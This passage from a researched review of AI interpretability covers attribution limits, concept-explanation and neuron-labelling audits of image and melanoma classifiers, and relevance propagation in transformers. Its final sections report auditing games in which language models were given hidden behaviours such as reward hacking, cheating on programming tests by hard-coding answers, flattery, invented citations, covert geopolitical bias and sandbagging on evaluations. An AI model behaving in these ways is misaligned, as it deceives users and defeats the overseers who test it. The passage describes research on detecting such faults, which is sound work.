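which is no better than tossing a coin. The same limit applies to deciding whether a feature matters at all near the actual input. This requires that the features vary continuously, that the baseline includes values some distance from the input, and that the models can take shapes like score B. Ordinary neural networks can, but a purely linear model cannot, and there the attributions work.

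A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results are limited evidence about heatmaps, because the researchers changed single pixels, whereas an auditor looks at whole regions such as a watermark.

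The theorems do not cover every attribution method. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features together can avoid it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the feature. Each random query detects such an effect at least 40% of the time, so five queries detect it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Testing ten features that may act together takes about 20,000 queries. Software can run that many, but testing all the pixels in a photograph this way would take far too many, so the auditor needs a way to choose which features to test, such as a heatmap.

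### Testing concept explanations

Researchers have also tested whether concept-based explanations are reliable. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reviews concept bottleneck models and related designs, which derive their answers from concepts. In one experiment it describes, researchers covered the part of a picture that contained a concept, and the model still reported values for that concept. As in the random-weights test, a report that remains after its supposed evidence is removed cannot have depended on that evidence. The model may have guessed the hidden feature from the rest of the picture, for example by recognising a bird's species and reporting the usual colour of its beak.

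A related fault is *concept leakage*, in which a concept's score carries extra information about the answer. In a model that grades knee x-rays, the score for "joint space" might also carry information about the grade that is unrelated to the joint space. A doctor who read the list of concepts would then see only part of the model's reasons. Small changes to a picture can also alter the reported concepts without changing the answer. Sinha and Zhang compared ten designs on six properties, including resistance to leakage and to small changes, and none had all six.

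Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, published a procedure for auditing concept explanations in July 2026. It needs only black-box access.

1. The software divides a picture into small regions and hides different combinations of them.
2. It runs the system on each altered picture and records how much the score for each concept changes.
3. It gives more weight to altered pictures that are closer to the original.
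4. It trains a small separate model to predict the changes from the hidden regions, which shows the regions that mattered for each concept.

The procedure then checks whether those regions are medically relevant, how well the small model predicts the changes, and whether hiding more of a concept's region changes its score more. It also repeats the analysis to see whether the results vary, and adds a date or a logo to the picture to see whether the explanation stays the same. If the explanation listed lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc before the logo was added and only lesions and blood vessels afterwards, the overlap would be 2/3.

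The researchers compared two ways of finding concepts in photographs of the retina. One used MedSAM, a program that outlines structures in medical images, and the other used a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. MedSAM was better at locating the relevant regions. The vision-language model's scores for blood vessels responded more faithfully when regions were hidden, and its explanations were more stable with some of the added marks. An auditor using only one of the five measures could have preferred either system, depending on the measure.

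For MedSAM, the small model accounted for 85% of the variation in the concept scores, so it imitates MedSAM's responses to altered pictures well. Rudin's objection to imitations still applies, because a good imitation can give the wrong reasons. Hiding regions also creates unfamiliar pictures, as in any deletion test. Finally, the study examined only the reported concepts, not a diagnosis based on them, and a system could report blood vessels reliably but base its diagnosis on something else.

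## A melanoma detector checked against medical criteria: auditing neurons with SemanticLens

With concept relevance propagation (CRP), a person has to look at each channel's example pictures and work out what they have in common, which takes too long for a whole network. The last layer of ResNet50v2, an image network trained on ImageNet, has 2,048 channels, and an auditor who spent two minutes on each would need about 68 hours for that layer alone. In a press release, Fraunhofer HHI (2025) contrasts AI models with the Airbus A340-600. Engineers have to understand and document what each of the plane's more than four million parts does, whereas the role of most neurons in an AI model is unknown.

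Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a second AI model to do most of the inspection of neurons. Several of the researchers had also worked on CRP. Their main medical example is a network that detects melanoma, which they checked against criteria that dermatologists use.

### How a second model labels the neurons

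The second model is usually a version of CLIP, which can compare pictures with text as well as with each other. It turns a picture or a phrase into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. A photograph of a palm tree and the words "palm tree" get similar embeddings. SemanticLens uses this in five steps:

1. For each neuron in the network under audit, the software finds the pictures that activate it most, usually 30. ("Neuron" here means a whole channel, whose activation the software averages over the picture.)
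2. It uses CRP to crop each picture to the part that mattered to the neuron.
3. CLIP embeds the cropped patches, and the software averages their embeddings. This reduces the influence of details that appear in only a few patches.
4. The auditor writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. CLIP embeds these phrases too, and the software compares them with each neuron.
5. CRP calculates how relevant each neuron was to the class in question.

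The comparison in the fourth step uses cosine similarity:

alignment = cos(neuron, concept) − cos(neuron, empty prompt).

The empty prompt is a phrase such as "an image of" with nothing after it. Subtracting it removes the similarity that a neuron's pictures would have to almost any caption. A neuron's valid score is its highest alignment with any phrase on the valid list, and its spurious score is the same for the spurious list. Suppose an auditor checking the class "ox" has one phrase on each list.

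| | cos with "curved horns" | cos with "palm tree" | cos with empty prompt | Valid score | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

Neuron 1 is valid and neuron 2 is spurious. Neuron 3 is almost as similar to "palm tree" as neuron 2 is, but it is even more similar to the empty prompt, so it matches neither list and the auditor should look at its pictures.

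The first step reintroduces a problem that CRP's inventors had pointed out. Channel 350 of VGG-16 responded most strongly to cars but mattered most for alligators, so a method that starts from the strongest activations would probably label it "car". The fifth step would still show that the channel was relevant to alligators, and an auditor might ask why a channel labelled "car" was helping to recognise them.

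### What TCAV can and cannot test

TCAV, the method that detected the hospital tag on x-rays when researchers supplied it as a concept, also checks a network against concepts that people choose. According to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), it calculates the share of a class's pictures for which the concept raises the class score. Its simple classifier, trained on examples of the concept and random pictures, gives a direction v in one layer's activations that leads towards the concept, for instance stripes. For each picture x of the class, the software then calculates

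S(x) = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activations) · v.

If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), S(x) is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, which is positive, so more of the concept would raise the score for that picture. If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. A meaningless direction can also produce a high score, so the procedure trains the classifier several times with different random pictures and accepts the concept only if the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

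Because the score counts only signs, a tiny effect on 80 pictures scores higher than a large effect on 60. Dreyer and colleagues also object that sensitivity differs from contribution, because contribution depends on how strongly the concept is present in the picture.

The bigger limitation for an auditor is that TCAV tests only the concepts someone has thought of. SemanticLens starts from the neurons, so it can reveal relevant neurons that match nothing on either list. It cannot identify what those neurons detect, but it shows the auditor which ones to examine.

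### Palm trees and carts in the class "ox"

Dreyer and colleagues first tried the audit on ResNet50v2 and the class "ox". They labelled the model's neurons with phrases about an ox's body, work, breeds and surroundings. Some relevant neurons matched none of these phrases, and their example pictures showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. All three often appear with oxen in ImageNet, for example in pictures of farmers ploughing a field. The watermark neuron was also highly relevant for the classes "safe", "Lakeland Terrier" and "bulletproof vest", so ResNet50v2 apparently uses watermarks to recognise safes, as VGG-16 does.

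The researchers added these discoveries to a list of spurious concepts, along with phrases such as "cart" and "savanna". Their list of valid concepts included phrases such as "curved horns", "wide muzzle" and "large muscular body". They ignored any neuron that never reached 2.8% of the relevance for "ox" on a test picture. The remaining neurons included some for horns and for short, rough fur, but also some for palm trees, Indian people and carts.

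A relevant neuron doesn't necessarily change the answer, so the researchers also tested the network's outputs. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pictures that had the spurious features but no ox, and compared the network's "ox" scores on these with its scores on real oxen. They measured the separation between the two groups with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen picture of an ox scores higher than a randomly chosen picture without one. If two pictures of oxen score 12 and 9 and two pictures without oxen score 10 and 4, the ox picture scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

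When the generated pictures contained only one of three features (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart), the AUC stayed above 0.98. With all three, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely predictions for more than half of the pictures. An auditor who tested each feature separately would have concluded that none of them did much harm.

The researchers ran the same test on VGG-16, in which they had found neurons for carts and savanna but none for palm trees. For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart through savanna, the AUC was below 0.9 in both networks. When palm trees replaced the savanna, ResNet50v2 reacted much more strongly than VGG-16. This is good evidence for the labels because the test used only the networks' outputs. However, it depends on the generated pictures containing no oxen, which someone has to check because an image generator may well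 add an ox to a cart.

Dreyer and colleagues then examined 26 other ImageNet classes, and in every one at least some of the relevant neurons were spurious or responded to the background. The network used snow to recognise shovels and children to recognise screwdrivers. It recognised steel drums partly through a neuron for Black people, which could lead to unfair treatment if anyone used the network to make decisions about people.

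For these classes the researchers listed only valid concepts, about 15 phrases for each class, and their choice of phrases affected what counted as a fault. The list for "red fox" includes "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", and the list for "pier" includes "open water view". A neuron that detects snow would therefore count as valid for a fox but as a fault for a shovel. This may be reasonable, since foxes do live in snowy places, but a network that relies on snow could still miss a fox in a car park. The result for all 26 classes is striking, but other lists would have produced a different number of faulty neurons.

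### The ABCDE rule as an audit list

Most of the list for the melanoma detector came from medicine. Dermatologists use the ABCDE rule to remember the warning signs of melanoma, and Dreyer and colleagues turned each letter into phrases.

| Letter | Some of the phrases |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | "asymmetric lesion", "irregular pigment network" |
| Border | "ragged border", "notched border" |
| Colour | "blue-white veil", "shades of black and brown" |
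| Diameter | "large lesion", "larger than 6mm" |
| Evolving | "crusty surface", "bleeding", "growing" |

The last two letters are hard for a network to assess from a single photograph. "Evolving" means that the lesion changes over time, and a crusty surface is at best an indirect sign of this. The lesion's size in millimetres can't be read from a close-up unless something in the picture shows the scale.

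The researchers added phrases for harmless lesions and other skin diseases, such as "regular border" and "cherry angioma". Their list of spurious features came partly from faults that earlier studies reported, and included hairs, plasters, rulers, ink marks, dark corners and red skin.

The 25,331 pictures came from a 2019 competition of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and were all taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The researchers grouped every diagnosis except melanoma as "other" and trained a VGG-16 network to tell the two groups apart. They labeled its neurons with WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, because an ordinary CLIP model might not recognize a blue-white veil. The test set had only 2,533 pictures, so they took 20 examples per neuron instead of 30.

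| Neurons found | On which list | Used mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-white veil, irregular streaks | Valid | Melanoma |
| Regular border | Valid | Other |
| Red skin (neuron 272) | Spurious | Other |
| Blue plaster (neuron 508) | Spurious | Other |
| Measuring scale (neuron 403) | Spurious | Both, slightly more for melanoma |

The detector had therefore learned some of the signs that dermatologists look for, but it also relied heavily on red skin and plasters. This could be dangerous, because both counted as evidence against melanoma. The test set contained no melanomas with red skin or a plaster, so a detector that ruled out melanoma in every such picture would have made no mistakes on them, and the fault would first appear when it missed a melanoma in a patient.

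The measuring scale is harder to judge. Doctors may be more likely to measure a lesion that worries them, in which case a ruler predicts melanoma only because someone was already suspicious. But a ruler also makes it possible to judge a lesion's diameter in a photograph, so a detector that read the scale would be applying the D in the rule. A label such as "measurement scale bar" doesn't show whether the detector reads the scale or only responds to the presence of a ruler.

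### Pruning and retraining

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. One was to prune 40 of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer because their labels were spurious. The other was to retrain the network. They used the neurons' example pictures to find and remove training pictures with artefacts, then pasted artificial plasters, rulers and similar objects onto randomly chosen pictures during retraining, so the artefacts no longer indicated the diagnosis.

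On test pictures without artefacts, both repairs helped slightly, and accuracy on melanomas rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, or seven more correct in every 500. The repaired detector still missed more than a quarter of the melanomas, so the audit had found real faults but not the main reason for the detector's errors.

To test whether the artefacts still mattered, the researchers added them to clean pictures. They cut plasters and rulers out of real photographs and pasted them in. For red skin they tinted the whole picture by mixing 70% of each pixel's colour with 30% of a pinkish red:

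- red → 0.7 × red + 0.3 × 231
- green → 0.7 × green + 0.3 × 128
- blue → 0.7 × blue + 0.3 × 151

Pruning hardly helped. With the red tint, the pruned network's accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by over 20%. One likely reason is that other neurons carry the same information more weakly, as several channels did with the watermark on safes. Labels can identify the neurons that respond mainly to an artefact, but pruning those neurons leaves some of its influence in place. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect of all three artefacts.

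The result for the tint is odd because the audit had found that red skin counts as evidence for "other", so adding red should have made these lesions easier to classify correctly. The tint may not imitate red skin well. Red skin surrounds a lesion, but the tint also changes the lesion itself, turning a dark brown pixel of (100, 60, 40) into a lighter, redder (139, 80, 73). Either the test measured the network's reaction to a strange colour, or the label "red skin" doesn't fully describe what the neurons do. An auditor would want to know which before approving the repaired network.

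Retraining also has a weakness, since the network was both trained and tested on images with pasted artefacts. The test artefacts, unlike those used in training, came from real photographs, which makes the test fairer, but photographs of new patients with real plasters would be a better check.

### How reliable the labels are

SemanticLens uses one black-box model to explain another. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that its explanations will be less reliable if the labelling model has too little knowledge of the field, is biased, or relies on spurious correlations. Their main safeguard is to choose a labelling model trained for the field, as they did with WhyLesionCLIP. The two models could still share faults. If the labelling model had learned from similar skin photographs to associate plasters with harmless lesions, it might place a plaster neuron near "harmless mole", and the auditor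 would approve the neuron.

For ImageNet networks, the researchers also measured how faithful the labels were. They generated 40 pictures for every possible label and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to them. A neuron's label then gets the score

(average response to its own label − lowest response to any label) / (highest response − lowest response).

If a neuron labelled "strawberry" has an average activation of 6 for generated images of strawberries, and its averages for all labels range from 0 to 8, the score is 0.75. The table compares SemanticLens with two other labelling methods, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, on 200 neurons from the last layer of each network. Broden is a set of 1,344 labels that includes colours, textures and parts of objects.

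| Network and labels | Random labels | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2, ImageNet classes | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| ResNet50v2, Broden | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet classes | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, Broden | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

All three methods did much better than chance, but SemanticLens was the weakest of them on VGG-16 with both sets of labels. It did better with a third set, of object parts and attributes. The weak results matter because the melanoma detector was also a VGG-16, and its labels described colour, texture and shape, which are closer to Broden than to the names of animals and objects. The researchers could not repeat the test on the detector because Stable Diffusion was not available for skin lesions, so the evidence for its labels is weaker than for the ox.

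The wording of the lists also matters. On the melanoma lists, "vascular blush" is a legitimate sign of a condition other than melanoma, while "vascular skin" and "redness of the skin" are spurious. Similarly, "white dots" is legitimate but "white spots" is spurious. A dermatologist may have good reasons for these distinctions, but the contrasted phrases probably have very similar embeddings, so a tiny difference in similarity could decide whether a neuron counts as medical knowledge or as a fault. An auditor could rephrase the lists and see which neurons change category.

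Fraunhofer HHI announced that SemanticLens works without human intervention, but its project page, *SemanticLens*, claims only "minimal human input". The second description fits the audits better, because people wrote the lists, examined the neurons that matched nothing, and decided that palm trees should not count as evidence of an ox.

### Measuring whether a neuron makes sense

A neuron's label is useful only if its examples have something in common, so Dreyer and colleagues propose measures that show when they don't. *Clarity* is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a neuron's example pictures. To calculate *polysemanticity*, they divide the examples into two groups, add up the embeddings in each, and subtract the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. A third measure, *redundancy*, is the average similarity between each neuron and its closest counterpart in the network.

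Suppose 18 of a neuron's 20 examples show dark streaks and two show rulers. For simplicity, assume that two pictures have a similarity of 1 if they show the same thing and 0 otherwise.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the average embedding to "dark streaks" | 0.99 |
| Similarity of the average embedding to "ruler" | 0.11 |
| Clarity | 308 / 380 = 0.81 |
| Polysemanticity | 1 − 0 = 1 |

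The two rulers barely change the average embedding, so the neuron would pass as valid, and its clarity is also high. Only the polysemanticity score reveals the problem, provided the software puts the two rulers in their own group. But four ordinary networks that the researchers trained on a small part of ImageNet had average polysemanticity scores between 83% and 92%, so a high score is weak evidence of a problem unless the auditor compares it with the scores of other neurons.

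The researchers checked the measures against 218 sets of answers from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some participants rated how clear a neuron's pictures were, and others counted the themes. A third group saw three sets of pictures, two of which came from the same neuron, and picked the odd one out. They were right 85.6% of the time, while a computer comparing embeddings was right over 97% of the time. The measures agreed well with people's judgements, with correlations above 0.74.

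The correlations may be somewhat too high, because the researchers discarded 88 of the original 306 sets of answers. Most of the discarded answers were too close to guessing, but for the odd-one-out task the researchers also removed people who did not show the expected pattern of confidence falling as the pictures became more similar. Even a perfect correlation would show only that people and the software agree about the pictures, not that the pictures represent everything the neuron does.

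Developers can also use these measures to make a network easier to audit. When Dreyer and colleagues penalised large activations while training a ResNet-34, average clarity rose from 45% to 60% and polysemanticity fell from about 92% to 67%. They trained the melanoma detector with a similar penalty. An auditor may find neurons harder to label in a detector trained without one. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, generally had less clear neurons than ResNets, and CRP did not yet work on them, so the researchers had to crop the pictures by a cruder method.

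### Later work and clinical evidence

Other researchers have since worked on some of these weaknesses. *LINE* (2026) points out that methods such as CLIP-Dissect still require the user to supply a list of candidate concepts. It instead has a language model write a free description of each neuron. This could help with neurons that match neither list, although the auditor would have to trust the language model as well. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) labels neurons using contrasting examples, and includes a case study with the same skin pictures and WhyLesionCLIP model.

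The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes an earlier framework for auditing melanoma detectors from the inside, developed by University of Washington and Stanford researchers who also wanted to know which factors determine such classifiers' predictions. If two independent methods agreed about the same detector, that would be stronger evidence than either gives alone.

There is some evidence that explanations help doctors. DKFZ's *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists* describes a 2025 eye-tracking study in which dermatologists needed less effort for difficult cases when an AI system explained its diagnoses. The study used a different system and looked at doctors making diagnoses rather than auditors looking for faults. Its researchers still planned to study the effects in everyday clinical work. For SemanticLens, Dreyer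 and colleagues list as future work the more basic task of testing whether a network with more spurious neurons makes more mistakes.

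## Language models with planted behaviours: whether internal access helps auditors

Researchers developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and concept relevance propagation (CRP) mainly on image networks. The language models behind chatbots have a different design, so both methods need new rules before auditors can use them on these models. An auditor checking a horse classifier wants to know why it gave an answer, but one checking a chatbot may first have to find out whether it has an unwanted tendency at all, such as favouring one country's interests when users ask about foreign policy.

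### Relevance in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers combine information from different tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the available keys to get a score for each, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to add up the values. In symbols,

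weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) and output = weights × V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the score xⱼ into the weight

sⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ).

The LRP rules for simple networks assume that a neuron multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Attention layers don't fit this assumption because they multiply activations by other activations. Softmax is also a problem, because raising one score lowers all the other weights. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) points out that relevance therefore can't pass through softmax unchanged.

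In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived rules for both steps. When the layer multiplies two activations, each gets half of the product's relevance. Suppose two tokens have values of 4 and 8 and scores of 1.1 and 0, which give them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 5, and its relevance is also 5.

| | Contribution to the output | Relevance of the value | Relevance of the weight |
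|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.75 × 4 = 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second token | 0.25 × 8 = 2 | 1 | 1 |

The rule for softmax then passes the weights' relevance back to the scores:

relevance of score i = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × ΣRⱼ),

where Rᵢ is the relevance of weight i. The first score gets 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or about −0.41, and the second gets nothing because it is zero. The negative sign makes sense. The first token has the smaller value, so a higher score for it pulls the output down towards 4. The two weights had a relevance of 2.5 between them, and the part that doesn't reach the scores goes to a constant. Softmax would have given each token a weight of 0.5 even if both scores had been zero, so the scores are not responsible for everything.

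Transformers also divide their activations at several points by a measure of the activations' overall size. A rule like the one for softmax would lose almost all the relevance at these steps, so AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged.

An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants too. In the example, it would assign relevances of 3 and 2 to the two values and none to the scores. This shows what each token contributed but not why the model attended to it. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also left out the feed-forward blocks, the layers of neurons between the attention layers.

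Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods with a deletion test. They replaced parts of the input starting with the most relevant, repeated the test starting with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. A larger area indicates a more faithful explanation.

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
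| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with the gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP did best in all three columns. On pictures, nearly all of its lead came from the gamma rule, and CP-LRP improved just as much with the same rule. On text, AttnLRP did clearly better without the gamma rule, so its lead there probably came from the new attention rules. Those rules are not the best choice everywhere. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) reports that CP-LRP conserved relevance substantially better than the full AttnLRP rules on the vision transformer it examined.

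### Whether CRP works on transformers

AttnLRP gives every neuron a relevance score, which is the main thing CRP needs. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation for the accompanying LXT software, suggests using these scores to help label a language model's neurons. *CRANE* (2026) uses a transformer version of LRP to estimate how much individual neurons contribute when a multilingual model works in a given language. CRP's next step, setting the relevance of all but the chosen neurons to zero, should also be possible in a transformer. But the AttnLRP paper doesn't test the resulting conditional maps, and SemanticLens still had to do without CRP on vision transformers in 2025. An auditor can therefore rank a language model's neurons by relevance, but there is much less evidence about single-concept maps for language models than for VGG-16.

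The AttnLRP researchers tried their ranking on Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One neuron in layer 17 stood out. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were about cold temperatures, and its outgoing weights favoured words such as "freezing" and "skiing". When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model completed the sentence with "sugary treats of the candy store". This is weak evidence about the cold neuron, because amplifying a sweets neuron might produce talk of sweets after almost any prompt. Switching off only the cold neuron would have been a better test of whether it represents cold.

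### Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

Audits of language models more often use sparse autoencoders, the extra networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of learned directions. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

z = f(Wₑh + bₑ) and ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d).

Here h is the list of activations, z is a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Once people or software have labelled the features, an auditor might see that a feature labelled "government regulation" was active at a certain word.

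An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The auditor selects the activations at some point in a text and asks, for instance, what topic they represent. The answers are in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of features. But the oracle is itself a black box, and a fluent answer may be wrong.

### The auditing game

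In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden behaviour, and auditors try to find it. The researchers know what the behaviour is, so they can measure how well the auditors do and which tools help.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues played such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores answers. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) lists the game among those in which internal tools clearly helped. But four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed. Because the only model had a planted fault, the game also could not show how often auditors find a fault that isn't there.

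People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could start afresh each time. They prepared 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours included flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. Both halves included easier and harder models, and the harder ones were less likely to confess.

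The investigator could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had another tool. In each configuration it investigated every model 16 times, for a total of 896 runs per configuration, and it ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another AI model judged that at least one guess matched the behaviour. This measure is generous, since a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which one was right.

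### What helped the investigator

The extra tools included both black-box and white-box methods. One white-box method, steering, adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model answers.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three black-box tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
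| Chat and reports from Petri, an AI auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools were all black-box. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

The best tool's 58.0% success rate is an average over models with very different results. The tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easier models trained on documents and 82.6% in the harder ones, so it must have found only about 31% in the 28 models trained on conversations. It has the model continue a plain text, which suits a model that learned its behaviour from documents. An auditor who doesn't know how a model acquired a fault can't count on that advantage.

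Sheshadri and colleagues also averaged the results of five white-box tools and compared the average with results from ordinary chat. The tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer directly into likely next words.

| Models | Average change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|
| Trained on documents, easier | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
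| Trained on conversations, easier | Hardly any, at about 34% |
| Trained on documents, harder | 3.5 points worse |
| Trained on conversations, harder | 3.8 points worse |

Averaged over all four groups, the tools' gains and losses roughly cancel. This average includes steering towards honesty, which lowered success by 13 points, so the other four tools must have raised it by about three points on average. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little in any group. On the harder models trained on conversations, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

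Internal tools could make a large difference for individual models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. In the easier version, trained on documents, the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, but two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15.

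Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find this, but with a black-box tool the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. This is likely because the sparse autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens read the model's activations on 50 general prompts. If a behaviour depends on who the user is, those activations may contain no trace of it.

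### Why useful output often did not help

Some tools produced relevant evidence that the investigator failed to turn into a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and describe three causes.

The investigator often used a tool poorly or not at all. It never called the plain version of the text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs where that version was available. It succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the plain version on behaviours that the version with a second model reliably exposed.

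Tools also distracted the investigators. Those that read Petri's reports questioned the model only about a third as often as those with ordinary chat, and half of them used those questions to ask about ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. The reports raised success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs with a model that agreed with users even when they were wrong, but lowered it from 60 runs to 37 with a model that withheld information to protect animals. Steering models towards honesty was worse because they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigators followed these false leads.

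The investigator also had trouble getting from a clue to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just output the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder provided a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating.

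A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as AI agents improve. People had similar trouble using explanations in the dog-breed study. Accurate output alone is not enough, so an auditor should test a tool together with the person or program that will use it.

### What probes contributed in the sandbagging game

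Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made its game harder by including sound models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave human auditors five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on tests than they could. The other three were sound, but two of them had odd behaviours that might look suspicious.

The auditors used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained the probes to detect whether the model was playing an honest or a dishonest character. A high score during a test meant that the model might be giving wrong answers deliberately. The table shows the results of the first phase.

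| Model | Truth | Probe results | Auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | High scores on many tests | 25% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | The probe failed the auditors' check | 93% |
| Baobab | Sound | False alarms caused by double negatives and repeated answer options | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | High compared with a small set of ordinary conversations | 91% |
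| Yew | Sound | No consistent rise | 95% |

The auditors were right only about Oak. They would have been right about three models if they had called every model sound. The probes were right about Cedar, but the auditors ignored them and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They had relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts, but the researchers who prepared the game had trained Cedar to make the same kinds of mistakes as a weaker model.

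The auditors could see that Baobab's double negatives were setting off false alarms in the probes, but they had no reliable way to correct for this. They could check a probe by instructing the model to do badly and seeing whether its scores rose. Oak's did not, so they discarded that probe. Maple's high scores disappeared when the researchers later compared them with a larger and more varied set of conversations. Choosing that comparison beforehand would have prevented one misleading result.

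In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models further. This helped them identify Cedar with 96% confidence and lower their suspicion of Maple, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak and ended with two right answers out of five. Because further training requires more than query access, part of the benefit of white-box access came from being able to change the model, which required no explanation of how it worked.

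After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbagging models. The most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusals, which an auditor might find suspicious. But the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, also had a highly active feature for refusing unethical requests, although it refused nothing in those tests. The researchers could not agree on how much this method would have helped the auditors.

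### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the training they used to plant behaviours tends to change a small, readable part of a model's activations, so their models may be easier to audit than one that acquired a fault gradually in ordinary training.

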